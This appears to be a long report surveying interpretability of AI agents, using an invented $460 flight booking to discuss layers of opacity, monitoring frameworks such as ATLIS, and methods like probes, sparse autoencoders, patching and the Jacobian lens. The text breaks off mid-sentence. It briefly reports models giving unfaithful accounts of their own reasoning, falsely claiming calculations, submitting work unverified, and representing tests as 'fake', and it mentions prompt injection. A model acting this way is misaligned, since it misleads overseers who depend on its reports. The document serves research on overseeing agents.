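# Layers of opacity in AI agents and the interpretability methods suited to each

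## How an AI agent works and what can be hidden in it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, uses some of that text to carry out actions such as running a command, searching a website or paying for a ticket. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses coding assistants to show how much more agents can now do. Early assistants gave suggestions within a single exchange, while current ones search a whole codebase, edit many files and run the result on the user's machine.

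A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out, with the access they have, why it acted as it did. When a model answers a single question, they can look for the reason in the question and in the model's computation. An agent's action may also stem from its plan, the output of a tool, a note saved last month or a message from another agent. This report calls each place where the cause may lie a layer.

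### One pass through the loop

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, is a convenient example because its code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens after a user types a request.

The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. The user's request is a small part of it and comes last, after a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developer or the user, and a note of the current directory. OpenAI's server supplies the system message and fixes the order of the first few items, so even a complete copy of what the harness sent differs slightly from the text the model received.

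The server then converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model processes these tokens and generates new text one token at a time. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Many current models begin with a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer or action. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request such as a shell command and the folder to run it in.

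The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the existing context and sends the longer text back to the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

An agent's history can outgrow the model's context window, which limits how many tokens the model can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a plain-language summary, but the current version uses an encrypted item instead. Many agents also keep notes after the conversation ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory in the context window, a working scratchpad, and long-term memory in a database, all managed by the harness. A note in the database can return to the context in a run weeks later.

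The harness carries messages, and according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it also controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where its state is kept and when it may stop. Ordinary code implements these choices, and an engineer could read it, but the model's own text may not mention any of them.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop more formally and adds a stage. The agent takes in an observation o and retrieves relevant memory m. The model then draws a proposed action a from π(a | o, m), a probability distribution over actions given the observation and the memory. A component checks the proposal, the harness executes what passes, and the memory updates for the next step. The same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs because the proposal is a random draw. The check also means that the executed action may differ from the proposed one.

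Many passes through the loop make up a trajectory. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as

(s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

Here st is the agent's internal state at step t, at is the action it takes, including tool calls, and ot is the observation that comes back. The run ends at step T in state sT. When Chaduvula and colleagues discuss why an agent acts at a given moment, they count its memory, the evidence it has retrieved, the tools available and its past observations as part of the current state. The notation has no separate symbol for activations, so someone with a complete record of every state, action and observation could still not know how the model got from one to the next.

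A trajectory is what happened, and a trace is the stored record of it, which may have gaps. When there are several agents, each one may see only part of the history. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) formalizes this by giving every agent i its own visible portion of the interaction history at each step t.

### An invented example: the $460 fare

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's booking service for a flight, with a $300 limit. The service's memory holds a $500 limit from an old trip. A planning agent takes the request and passes the task to a booking agent, but the message it sends (the handoff) omits the $300 limit. The booking agent buys a $460 fare.

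The price breaks the traveller's limit and respects the old one, which makes the note in memory an obvious suspect. But the price shows only that the purchase is compatible with a $500 limit. A booking agent that never read the note, and had no limit at all, could have picked the same flight. The cause could lie in any of these places:

- The planning agent's model had the $300 limit in its context and may have given it too little weight as it computed the next step.
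- The plan may have dropped the price, or replaced $300 with $500.
- The handoff lacked the limit, though that leaves open why the planning agent left it out.
- Memory may have supplied the old limit to the planning agent, to the booking agent, to both or to neither.
- The search tool may have returned no fare under $300, or failed to list one that existed.
- The booking agent's model may have had enough information to stop and ask, and bought the ticket anyway.
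- The harness may have cut the limit from a long context, or sent the payment through without checking the price against it.

Several of these can be true at once. Published schemes sort such places into layers in different ways, but the facts above are too few for a diagnosis under any of them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the traveller complains and the service replies that it chose the best flight within a $500 budget. That reply is an explanation, an account that one party gives to another, and it may not be the real reason for the choice. Interpretability is an understanding of the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Zhu and colleagues remark that writers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say in a footnote to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that they do so themselves. The distinction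 matters for agents because an agent can produce fluent accounts of its own conduct whether or not anybody understands the mechanism.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) splits explanation into a cognitive process, a product and a social process. In the cognitive process, someone identifies the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The product is the resulting explanation, and in the social process the explainer conveys enough of it for the other person to understand. Selection is unavoidable because a full causal history of the $460 purchase would include every item in both agents' contexts, which no traveller would read. But selection can also make an account misleading even when every statement in it is true.

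Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning that led to the output. The reply about the $500 budget is plausible because it fits both the price and the note. It is faithful only if the note reached the booking agent, directly or through the plan, and affected the choice.

Reading the reply more closely will not show whether its explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking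 highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. It reports parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Anthropic also says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that what it captures may include artefacts of the tools. Still, this one case shows that a standard, sincere-sounding explanation can describe a procedure the model did not use.

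An explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. Any interpretation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space. For example, an agent's account of why it searched for flights might be quite faithful, while its account of why it chose one of them might be much less so.

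### Four reasons a cause stays hidden

The simplest reason is that nobody recorded it. According to Zhu and colleagues, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths, intermediate states or exchanges between agents. They also find that current tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. If the travel company logged the purchase but not the notes that entered each context, the question about the $500 limit may be impossible to answer. Rerunning the booking is of limited help because the model may sample a different action and the fares may have changed.

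Other records exist but people cannot read them, and activations are the main example. Anthropic's researchers write that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers", and that untangling the computation behind a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Unlike activations, the history that Codex keeps after compaction is unreadable only because it is encrypted, so someone with the key could read it.

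An agent's chain of thought, stated plan and closing message are in plain words but may be untrue. Chaduvula and colleagues call such reasoning self-reported and warn that it can diverge from what drives behaviour, especially when tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents dominate later decisions. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it inside the model. For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues propose comparing each stated intention with the action, tool output and change of state that followed, and flagging mismatches. This catches false reports of what the agent did, but it is less effective against false reports of why, because an agent can give a false reason for an action it reports correctly.

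The last difficulty is that the cause of a failure may be spread over many steps, none of which looks wrong, even when every line of the record is legible and true. Zhu and colleagues sketch an error in perception at step t that constrains the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and produces a visible failure only at t+7. In the flight case, a handoff without a price could be harmless if the booking agent looks up the limit for itself, and looking up the limit in memory is harmless if the memory is current. Someone who approves each step separately will therefore approve the whole run. Finding the cause requires a way to connect the steps, which more logging does not provide by itself.

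### What each person can see

An older classification attributes some of the opacity to people and institutions. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity due to deliberate corporate or state secrecy, to technical illiteracy, and to machine-learning algorithms and their scale. A company can end secrecy by disclosure, and a course in programming reduces illiteracy, but neither changes the system.

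Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in defining a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. In his example of a bank's loan-risk system, the teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know the variables that connect input to output. Similarly, the traveller with the $460 ticket may want to know only whether the company ignored an instruction, but the company wants to know which component to repair.

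They also differ in what they can see. The traveller sees the confirmation and whatever else the app displays. The company runs the harness, so it can log contexts, tool calls, handoffs and memory. But if it rents its model from a developer, it usually can't see the activations or the full chain of thought. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers receive a summary of the reasoning, never the raw text, and a setting controls whether the summary appears at all. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back unchanged at the next step. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise says that users get only a summary of the reasoning, for safety reasons.

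Encryption can also interfere with experiments. Suppose the company wants to delete the $500 note from a recorded run and see whether the booking changes. According to an Anthropic support page, the service returns an error on certain models and accounts if the customer has altered the messages before an earlier block of reasoning. The company can remove the block and proceed, but the model then works without that reasoning. The rerun would lack both the note and the reasoning, and either difference could explain a changed booking.

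A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can see more of the model's workings than a company that uses a hosted one. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to pass on the full reasoning of its open-weight models. OpenAI does not provide the full reasoning of its hosted models. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also record its activations, though interpreting them is a separate problem.

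The developer of a hosted model has the parameters and can in principle inspect both activations and raw reasoning, but it may have much less information about the circumstances that produced them. The travel company holds its own database and harness code, and the developer receives only what the harness puts into a context. The developer may not retain even that. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data. If the travel company had opted out, it would hold reasoning that it cannot read, and OpenAI could read it only when the company sent it back.

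## How researchers divide agent opacity into layers

The travel company and the developer of its model each see a different part of the $460 booking. To split the investigation, they would need a list of places to look. Researchers have published several lists that might work, but some list parts of the agent, some list reasons why a person can't understand it, and one mostly lists jobs for the people who oversee it.

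### Lists of components

Zhu and colleagues go through an agent system part by part and name six sources of difficulty:

- **Reasoning and planning.** Who broke the goal into sub-tasks, and why did the agent replan one of them?
- **Action.** When several agents call tools, pass on the outputs and retry failed calls, which of them decided on the harmful step?
- **Memory.** How do outdated or biased notes shape the current reasoning?
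- **Coordination.** Which message did an agent misunderstand, and do the agents share the same context?
- **Collective behaviour.** Why did the whole system go wrong, for example when an automated research project drifted into irrelevant exploration?
- **Human reviewers.** What do the people who read the explanations bring to them?

The last entry draws on research suggesting that laypeople trust explanations that represent the model accurately, while domain experts trust explanations that match what they already know. An experienced travel agent might accept the reply about a $500 budget because many clients have one. This is a real problem, but it concerns the reader of the explanation rather than the agent. Collective behaviour also fits poorly, because it is not a component. The other four entries are places where a cause could lie.

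Explaining each part of an agent might not explain the whole. Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator with a map of the pixels that mattered to an image model, a set of weights over the words that mattered to a language model, and a log of tool calls. These have no common unit, so the investigator can't easily tell whether a misread image or a badly chosen tool did more damage. They make a related complaint about Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs. They also call it intractable to work out which request failed, and why, when a busy service handles many users at once. That seems too strong for finding the failed request, because a harness can stamp every record with an identifier for its run. It is harder to tell whether a shared resource or a bad decision caused the failure.

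*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) looks at the connections between parts instead. Each agent has its own loop of acting, sensing and adapting, and this loop feeds larger ones where agents meet people, other agents and the environment. When one agent sets a goal for another, the pair is free to choose goals in a way that neither agent is alone. As the chain of delegation grows, the user's original instruction also constrains each new goal less. The missing $300 limit could be a small example of this. Miehling and colleagues also suggest that abilities such as causal reasoning could emerge from interactions among simpler agents. They support this mostly with parallels from psychology and neuroscience, but their point about delegation doesn't depend on it.

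### Sorting by obstacle, purpose and audience

Someone may be unable to find the cause of an agent's behavior because nobody kept a log or because nobody can interpret an activation, and these problems need different remedies. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, separate such cases by what that person lacks.

Facchini and Termine use "access opacity" for cases where someone can't locate the relevant elements of a system or work out what each one does. The causes they give resemble the secrecy, illiteracy and scale described in *How the machine thinks*. They apply the idea separately to the training data, the training procedure and the resulting model. They describe the procedure and the model at five levels, from a general statement of the functions computed down to the physical execution on hardware. Like Zednik, they hold that what someone needs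 to know depends on their purpose.

Semantic opacity concerns meaning. Someone who has every number in a neural network may still not know what information the numbers hold, which Facchini and Termine call content opacity, or what reasoning the calculations amount to, which they call inferential opacity. Link opacity arises when scientists use a model to study something in the world but can't learn from the model about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind it. For instance, a model could predict air fares very well without helping an economist understand why they rise.

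Any of the three forms can occur without the others, although one can cause another. Link opacity is mostly irrelevant to why an agent acted, but access opacity and semantic opacity are useful here. Codex's encrypted history is an example of access opacity, while the activations of an open-weight model are largely an example of semantic opacity for the company that runs it.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, sort methods along five axes. The first is which of seven things to make visible: the agent's goal, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, the policies that constrain it, or the outcomes. The second is the purpose, such as faithfulness, usefulness, legal compliance or fairness. The third is the how, including the agent's own written reasoning, interventions on its activations, signed logs and interactive questioning. The fourth is the timing,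 which can be at design time, during the run or afterwards. The fifth is the audience. For the same run, a traveller might need a plain summary and a way to appeal, a developer the full trace, and an auditor a signed record to replay.

The fifth axis in particular adds something the component lists lack. But the seven entries on the first axis differ in how directly they can be observed. A harness can log a tool's output exactly, whereas an investigator may have to infer a belief or a goal from behaviour or activations. The seven don't include messages between agents, which Raza and colleagues cover in a separate extension. Their table of methods also lists sparse autoencoders and activation patching, two techniques for studying a model's activations, under the full trajectory, though neither could by itself follow the $500 note from the database to the purchase. The scheme organises existing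 literature, and Raza and colleagues leave tests on deployed systems and with users to future work.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides interpretability only by method, into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic approaches. This suits a course on methods, but someone investigating why an agent's booking failed has to decide where in the agent to look before choosing a method.

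### ATLIS and its five layers

ATLIS, short for Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack, makes the most explicit use of the word "layer". Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues propose its five layers in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and apply each layer at five stages: before deployment, during deployment, in normal operation, during an incident and after it. They argue more broadly that engineers should build interpretability into agents as capabilities grow, fit the methods to distinct kinds of opacity, and keep using them for as long as the system runs.

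The Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems* fills in all 25 combinations of layer and stage. Two of the five stages show the difference between routine and emergency work. (A circuit, in the second row, is a group of connected parts inside a model that together perform some function.)

| ATLIS layer | In normal operation | During an incident |
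|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time behavioural monitoring | Compare actions with a recorded baseline | Judge severity and isolate the actions that contributed |
| 2. Mechanistic circuit analysis | Sample a few critical decision pathways | Trace the failure to particular activations or circuits |
| 3. Abstraction-level bridging | Compare reasoning traces with expected patterns | Find the plan, reasoning step or memory operation that went wrong |
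| 4. Multi-agent analysis | Watch for irregular messages and failed delegation | Decide whether the failure began in one agent or between agents |
| 5. Safety and alignment | Check actions against set limits | Contain the harm and bring in a person |

The stages also limit the resources needed. Before release, the team runs the agent through test scenarios and sets its limits. During the rollout, it records which tools the agent normally uses, in what order, and how long its decisions take. Lightweight monitoring then continuously compares live behaviour with this baseline, while the team samples the model's internals only lightly. If an incident occurs, analysts extract the full circuits offline, which is the most resource-intensive step. When the agent breaks a limit, the response escalates from logging it to warning someone, blocking the action and shutting the agent down. Afterwards,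 the team uses what it has learned to adjust the monitors and limits.

Some selectivity of this kind is unavoidable because a circuit analysis can take hours for a single short prompt. But the deeper layers depend on the first alarm. In the $460 booking, the agents search, choose and pay with the usual tools at the usual speed, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour may have nothing to flag. The safety layer would stop the payment only if somebody had turned this traveller's $300 limit into a check the harness could apply. And if the planning agent was already dropping price limits during the rollout, the fault would be part of the baseline.

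*Position* illustrates the scheme with a system whose palliative care referrals diverge over time. Layer 1 flags the drift, layers 2 to 4 trace it to a handoff and to the weight the system gives certain memories, and layer 5 checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician. Zhu and colleagues say that model-centred methods would miss the cause because it lies in interactions over time. The Vector Institute's project page labels the case illustrative, and the conference slides give no patient data, error rates or comparison with another method. The reasoning is still sensible, since a study of one output wouldn't reveal that an earlier handoff had changed the information behind it. However, the example assumes that the hospital can analyse the model's circuits. A hospital that rents its model would need the developer's help to do that, and also to update the circuits so that the failure doesn't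 recur, which is the follow-up that the Vector Institute's grid prescribes for layer 2.

ATLIS is less convincing as a list of places to look. *Position* names four kinds of opacity (behavioural, mechanistic, coordination and safety) but has five layers. The extra layer links circuits to higher-level reasoning, which is a way to reduce opacity rather than a place to find it. Behavioural monitoring is also an activity, directed at what observers can already see, and the safety layer consists of setting and enforcing limits. Only the model's circuits and the exchanges between agents are clearly places. Tools and memory have no layer of their own and appear inside other layers, in the baseline of tool use and in the mapping from memory retrieval to circuits.

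Yet *Position* returns to the component list when it advises engineers to make module boundaries traceable and to instrument planning, memory and tool calls. ATLIS is better read as a plan for a deployment team, which has to decide who checks what, when and at what cost. The similarity between ATLIS, the component list and the five axes isn't independent support for any of them, because all three come from researchers at or around the Vector Institute in Toronto, and ATLIS shares authors with both of the others.

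### When training merges the components

Any list of components assumes that the agent has separate components. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, argue that this is becoming less true. They describe older agents with the formula

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

where π_θ is the model's own policy, its learned way of choosing what to output, and θ stands for its parameters. The function f_pipeline is the external code or prompt that turns the policy into an action a. In the newer kind of agent, which they call model-native, the pipeline disappears from the formula:

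π_agent ≡ π_θ

The agent's policy is now the model's policy. Developers achieve this mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes without specifying the steps. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as an early model that learned to plan this way, and o3 as one that learned when and how to use tools. A method called Chain-of-Agents also moves teamwork into the parameters by training a single model on records of several agents working together. The model then handles tasks with several roles without outside coordination.

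This is a serious objection to dividing opacity into layers. If the travel company replaced its two agents with one model trained end to end, the model would take in the $300 limit and book a $460 ticket, with no planning agent or handoff to inspect. The question of whether the plan or the memory was at fault might then have no clear answer, because the model may not compute them separately. Sang and colleagues themselves say the older pipelines have "a degree of interpretability", and they list interpretability as a difficulty for models that learn to correct their own errors.

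But their second formula describes only how the agent chooses. To buy a ticket, the model still has to send a request to a booking system and receive a reply, and both pass through software that can record them. Sang and colleagues expect this outer layer to remain but change roles, providing communication between agents, keeping memories consistent across platforms, and helping people trace what agents do. Some of the new training may even make traces more informative. In a system called MemAct, the model manages its own context by calling a tool, so a harness could log each call for later investigators, though not the model's reason for making it.

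The reply works less well for memory that isn't stored as text. MemoryLLM, another system in the survey, keeps memories as hidden vectors that it updates while it processes text. The travel company could save every vector and still not find a $500 limit in them. In Facchini and Termine's terms, the problem is now semantic rather than one of access, so better logging would not solve it. The reply can also fail for plans, because a model can work towards a goal without writing its plan down.

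The extent of this transition varies. Sang and colleagues forecast that it will occur between 2025 and 2027. They also acknowledge that many practitioners still regard working agents as 90 per cent engineering, citing a LinkedIn post for the figure. For now, an investigator can expect to find both designs, often in the same product.

### The case for looking inside the model first

If training is merging the components, it may be better to focus on the model. Suppose both limits, $300 and $500, were in the booking agent's context. A perfect log would show both limits but not which one the model acted on. Notes, tool results and messages can affect the agent's choices only through the model's computation, so someone who could read that computation could study all of them in one place. They might also be able to read it before the agent acts, whereas a trace usually helps only afterwards.

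*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, and then applies probes, small classifiers that predict a property from those features. The probes were tested on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B IT, using trajectories held out of training. Before any call was made, they detected whether a step needed a tool and how risky the tool call would be. They were most reliable at catching cases where the agent should have used a tool and didn't. The risk predictions called for more caution when the definition of risk changed between sets of tools.

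When the researchers removed the selected features, the monitor's reading changed. This shows that the monitor relied on those features, but it's weaker evidence that the model used them to decide. Another way to find out which limit mattered is to delete one from the context and run the step again. This needs no access to activations, although encrypted reasoning can complicate it. The booking agent's activations would not show who had saved the $500 note or why the handoff lacked a price.

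*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) expects interpretability to help with auditing agents' decisions, but says it can't yet replace thorough tests of behaviour because faithfulness and scale remain open problems. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) labels what agents do over a run, and one pattern it found was agents submitting their work without verifying it. It proposes connecting behaviour to internals by training probes to look for the internal counterparts of labels such as planning and reflecting. If the probes worked, an analyst who found a suspicious pattern in the trace would know what to look for in the activations.

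### Layers that an investigator can separate

The dispute over end-to-end training suggests a practical test for a layer, which is whether someone can record or change what is there without changing everything else. The model's activations meet this test, given the right access. So do its written reasoning and plans, its tool calls, the notes and other text in its context, and the messages between agents. An unwritten plan does not, so it belongs with the model's internals.

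The harness has no row in the table below because it runs through several of these layers. The fault belongs under context if the harness cuts the $300 limit from a long context, but under tool calls if it lets the payment through without a price check. Collective behaviour has no row either, because it is a pattern across rows, and finding its cause means connecting records from several of them. Among the methods, replay means rerunning a recorded trajectory from a chosen step, with or without a change, and activation patching means replacing activations in one run with those from another to test what causes an output.

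| Layer | Question | What stays hidden | Suitable methods | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | How did the model turn this context into this output? | What the activations represent and which of them affect the output | Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching | Parameters and activations, from an open-weight model or through the developer |
| Stated reasoning and plans | Did the stated reason or plan drive the action? | Whether the text matches the computation; with many hosted models, the full text itself | Comparing plans with later actions; editing the reasoning and rerunning the step | The full chain of thought and permission to alter it |
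| Tool calls | Why this tool and these inputs, and did the result matter? | The reason for the choice; errors in the tool's output; changes made by the harness | Call logs; replay with a tool or result changed; probes before the call | Harness logs and a safe copy of the tools; activations for probes |
| Memory and context | Which text reached the model, and did it change the action? | What the agent saved, retrieved or ignored, and what the harness cut or compressed | Logs of reads and writes; tracing a note to its origin; replay without the note | The memory store with its history, and the full context at each step |
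| Messages between agents | Where did information disappear or change? | What each agent knew, and why it left something out | Message logs; graphs of who passed what to whom; replay with a corrected handoff | Records from every agent, including those that other companies run |

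## Reading the model's internal computation

When the booking agent bought the $460 fare, its model generated the tool call from its context one token at a time. For each token in the context, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads this list and adds to it. This report calls these layers "network layers" to distinguish them from layers of opacity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain that the list encodes little more than the current token at the first network layer, and that a fixed matrix converts it into scores for the next token at the last. A trace records none of the computation in between. A model with 60 network layers produces 600,000 versions of these lists for a context of 10,000 tokens, and 60 more for every token it writes.

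If both price limits were in the context, an investigator would want to know whether the model represented the $300 limit as the one that applied, and whether that representation affected the purchase. Many methods answer only the first question, because an activation can hold information that has no effect on the rest of the network.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe looks for one property that a researcher chose in advance. The researcher collects activations h from one network layer and gives each a label y, for example 1 if the fare on offer exceeded the traveller's limit and 0 if it didn't. Training then finds weights w and an offset b for the formula

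p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A trained probe takes so little compute that it can run at every token of a long transcript.

When a probe is wrong, it has usually picked up something that merely accompanies the property. If most of the over-limit examples involved business class, the probe may detect business class instead of whether the trip is over the limit. Testing it on other kinds of trips would expose this. But even an accurate probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the label.

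A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises as the idea that a model has more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero:

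f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the activation rebuilt from those features. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Increasing λ reduces the number of active features a person has to interpret, but the rebuilt activation loses detail. Usually, another language model then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most.

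A feature's label may be too broad or wrong, and a rare concept may have no feature. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good explanations. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) warns that rebuilding the activations of a changed run may not reproduce that run's behaviour. Without a further experiment, a list of active features, like a probe's reading, shows only what the activation correlates with.

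### Patching, steering and circuit tracing

Activation patching changes the output of one component in a model to test whether that component affects the model's behavior. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes running the model on two prompts, then repeating the first run with one component's output replaced by its value from the second. In the flight example, the prompts could differ only in whether the limit is $300 or $500. If the patched $300 run ends in the $460 purchase, that component carried information that affected the choice.

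The result holds for those two prompts and may not hold for others. A patch with no effect is hard to interpret, because another component may supply the same information. Mixing two runs can also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

Researchers can also patch single features of a sparse autoencoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the formula

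h′ = h + λ Σ [z_j(h_donor) − z_j(h)] d_j

where z_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction in the activation, λ now sets the size of the edit, and the sum runs over the selected features. The test was whether copying five features from a donor prompt would change the verb that a model preferred. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the standard features never succeeded on any of 512 prompts, and the best alternative averaged 9 per cent. Five features may have been too few. Still, a feature that responds to the right sentences may not be one that controls the output.

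Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of copying a value from another run:

h′ = h + αv

According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), v is often the average activation over contexts with some property minus the average over contexts without it. The number α sets the steering strength, and too large a value can make the output incoherent. If adding a "strict budget" direction makes the booking agent refuse the fare, the direction can cause refusals, though the agent may not have used it in the original run. The same paper cites evidence that a feature's interpretability only weakly predicts its usefulness for steering, so a clearly labelled feature can still steer the model poorly.

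Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. Circuit tracing estimates many effects at once and presents them as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and each arrow shows how strongly one feature affected another feature or the output. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group the remaining nodes to make the graph readable. Anthropic used this kind of analysis to find that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths.

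The arrows in an attribution graph are estimates of causal effects. A gradient describes the result of a small change, and deleting a feature entirely may have a different effect. The graph also omits anything the features don't capture, and many weak arrows could together be important. Researchers therefore check the main arrows by patching or steering.

### The Jacobian lens

All of these methods produce numbers that somebody has to interpret. Techniques called lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the model's final step, which converts numbers to words, and applies it to activations from an earlier layer. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but poorly near the beginning, where the model represents information differently.

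Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, correct for that difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change in the activation h at network layer ℓ and token position t alters the final activation at that position and later ones. The Jacobian, a matrix of gradients, contains these effects, and they average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

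lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's own conversion matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The top entries are the words that this activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model wrote it. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions in the activation and changed nothing else, the model wrote "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

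That could be true of any direction that encodes a sport. So Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's full representation into a part made from a few lens directions, which accounted for about 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5 per cent. The remainder's effect disappeared when they also prevented it from changing the lens directions later in the network. This is good evidence that the lens picks out a small part of the activation with an unusually strong influence on what the model can report.

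The lens can also reveal steps that never reach the output. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive network layers. In another example, the readout flagged search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a tool's output to redirect an agent. In alignment tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

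But much of what a model does may bypass these directions. Anthropic reports that when this part of the activation was suppressed, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning, so the lens might show little during a routine tool call. The lens also works with single tokens, whereas "the limit on this trip is $300" takes several, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Outside Anthropic, *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with conscious access in the brain, but using the lens on agents doesn't depend on that comparison.

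### Sentences about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training that lets it answer questions about an activation. The researcher inserts the activation into the oracle's input alongside a question in plain words. For example, an investigator could ask which price limit the booking agent's model was applying. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

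The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. To find out whether a model represented its situation as a test, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", then reversed the order of the two words and averaged the scores, because an oracle may favour whichever it read last. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the known faults of oracles, along with a subtler one called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models trained to keep a secret word and reports that fine-tuned oracles had blind spots for particular concepts.

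Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) dispense with the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

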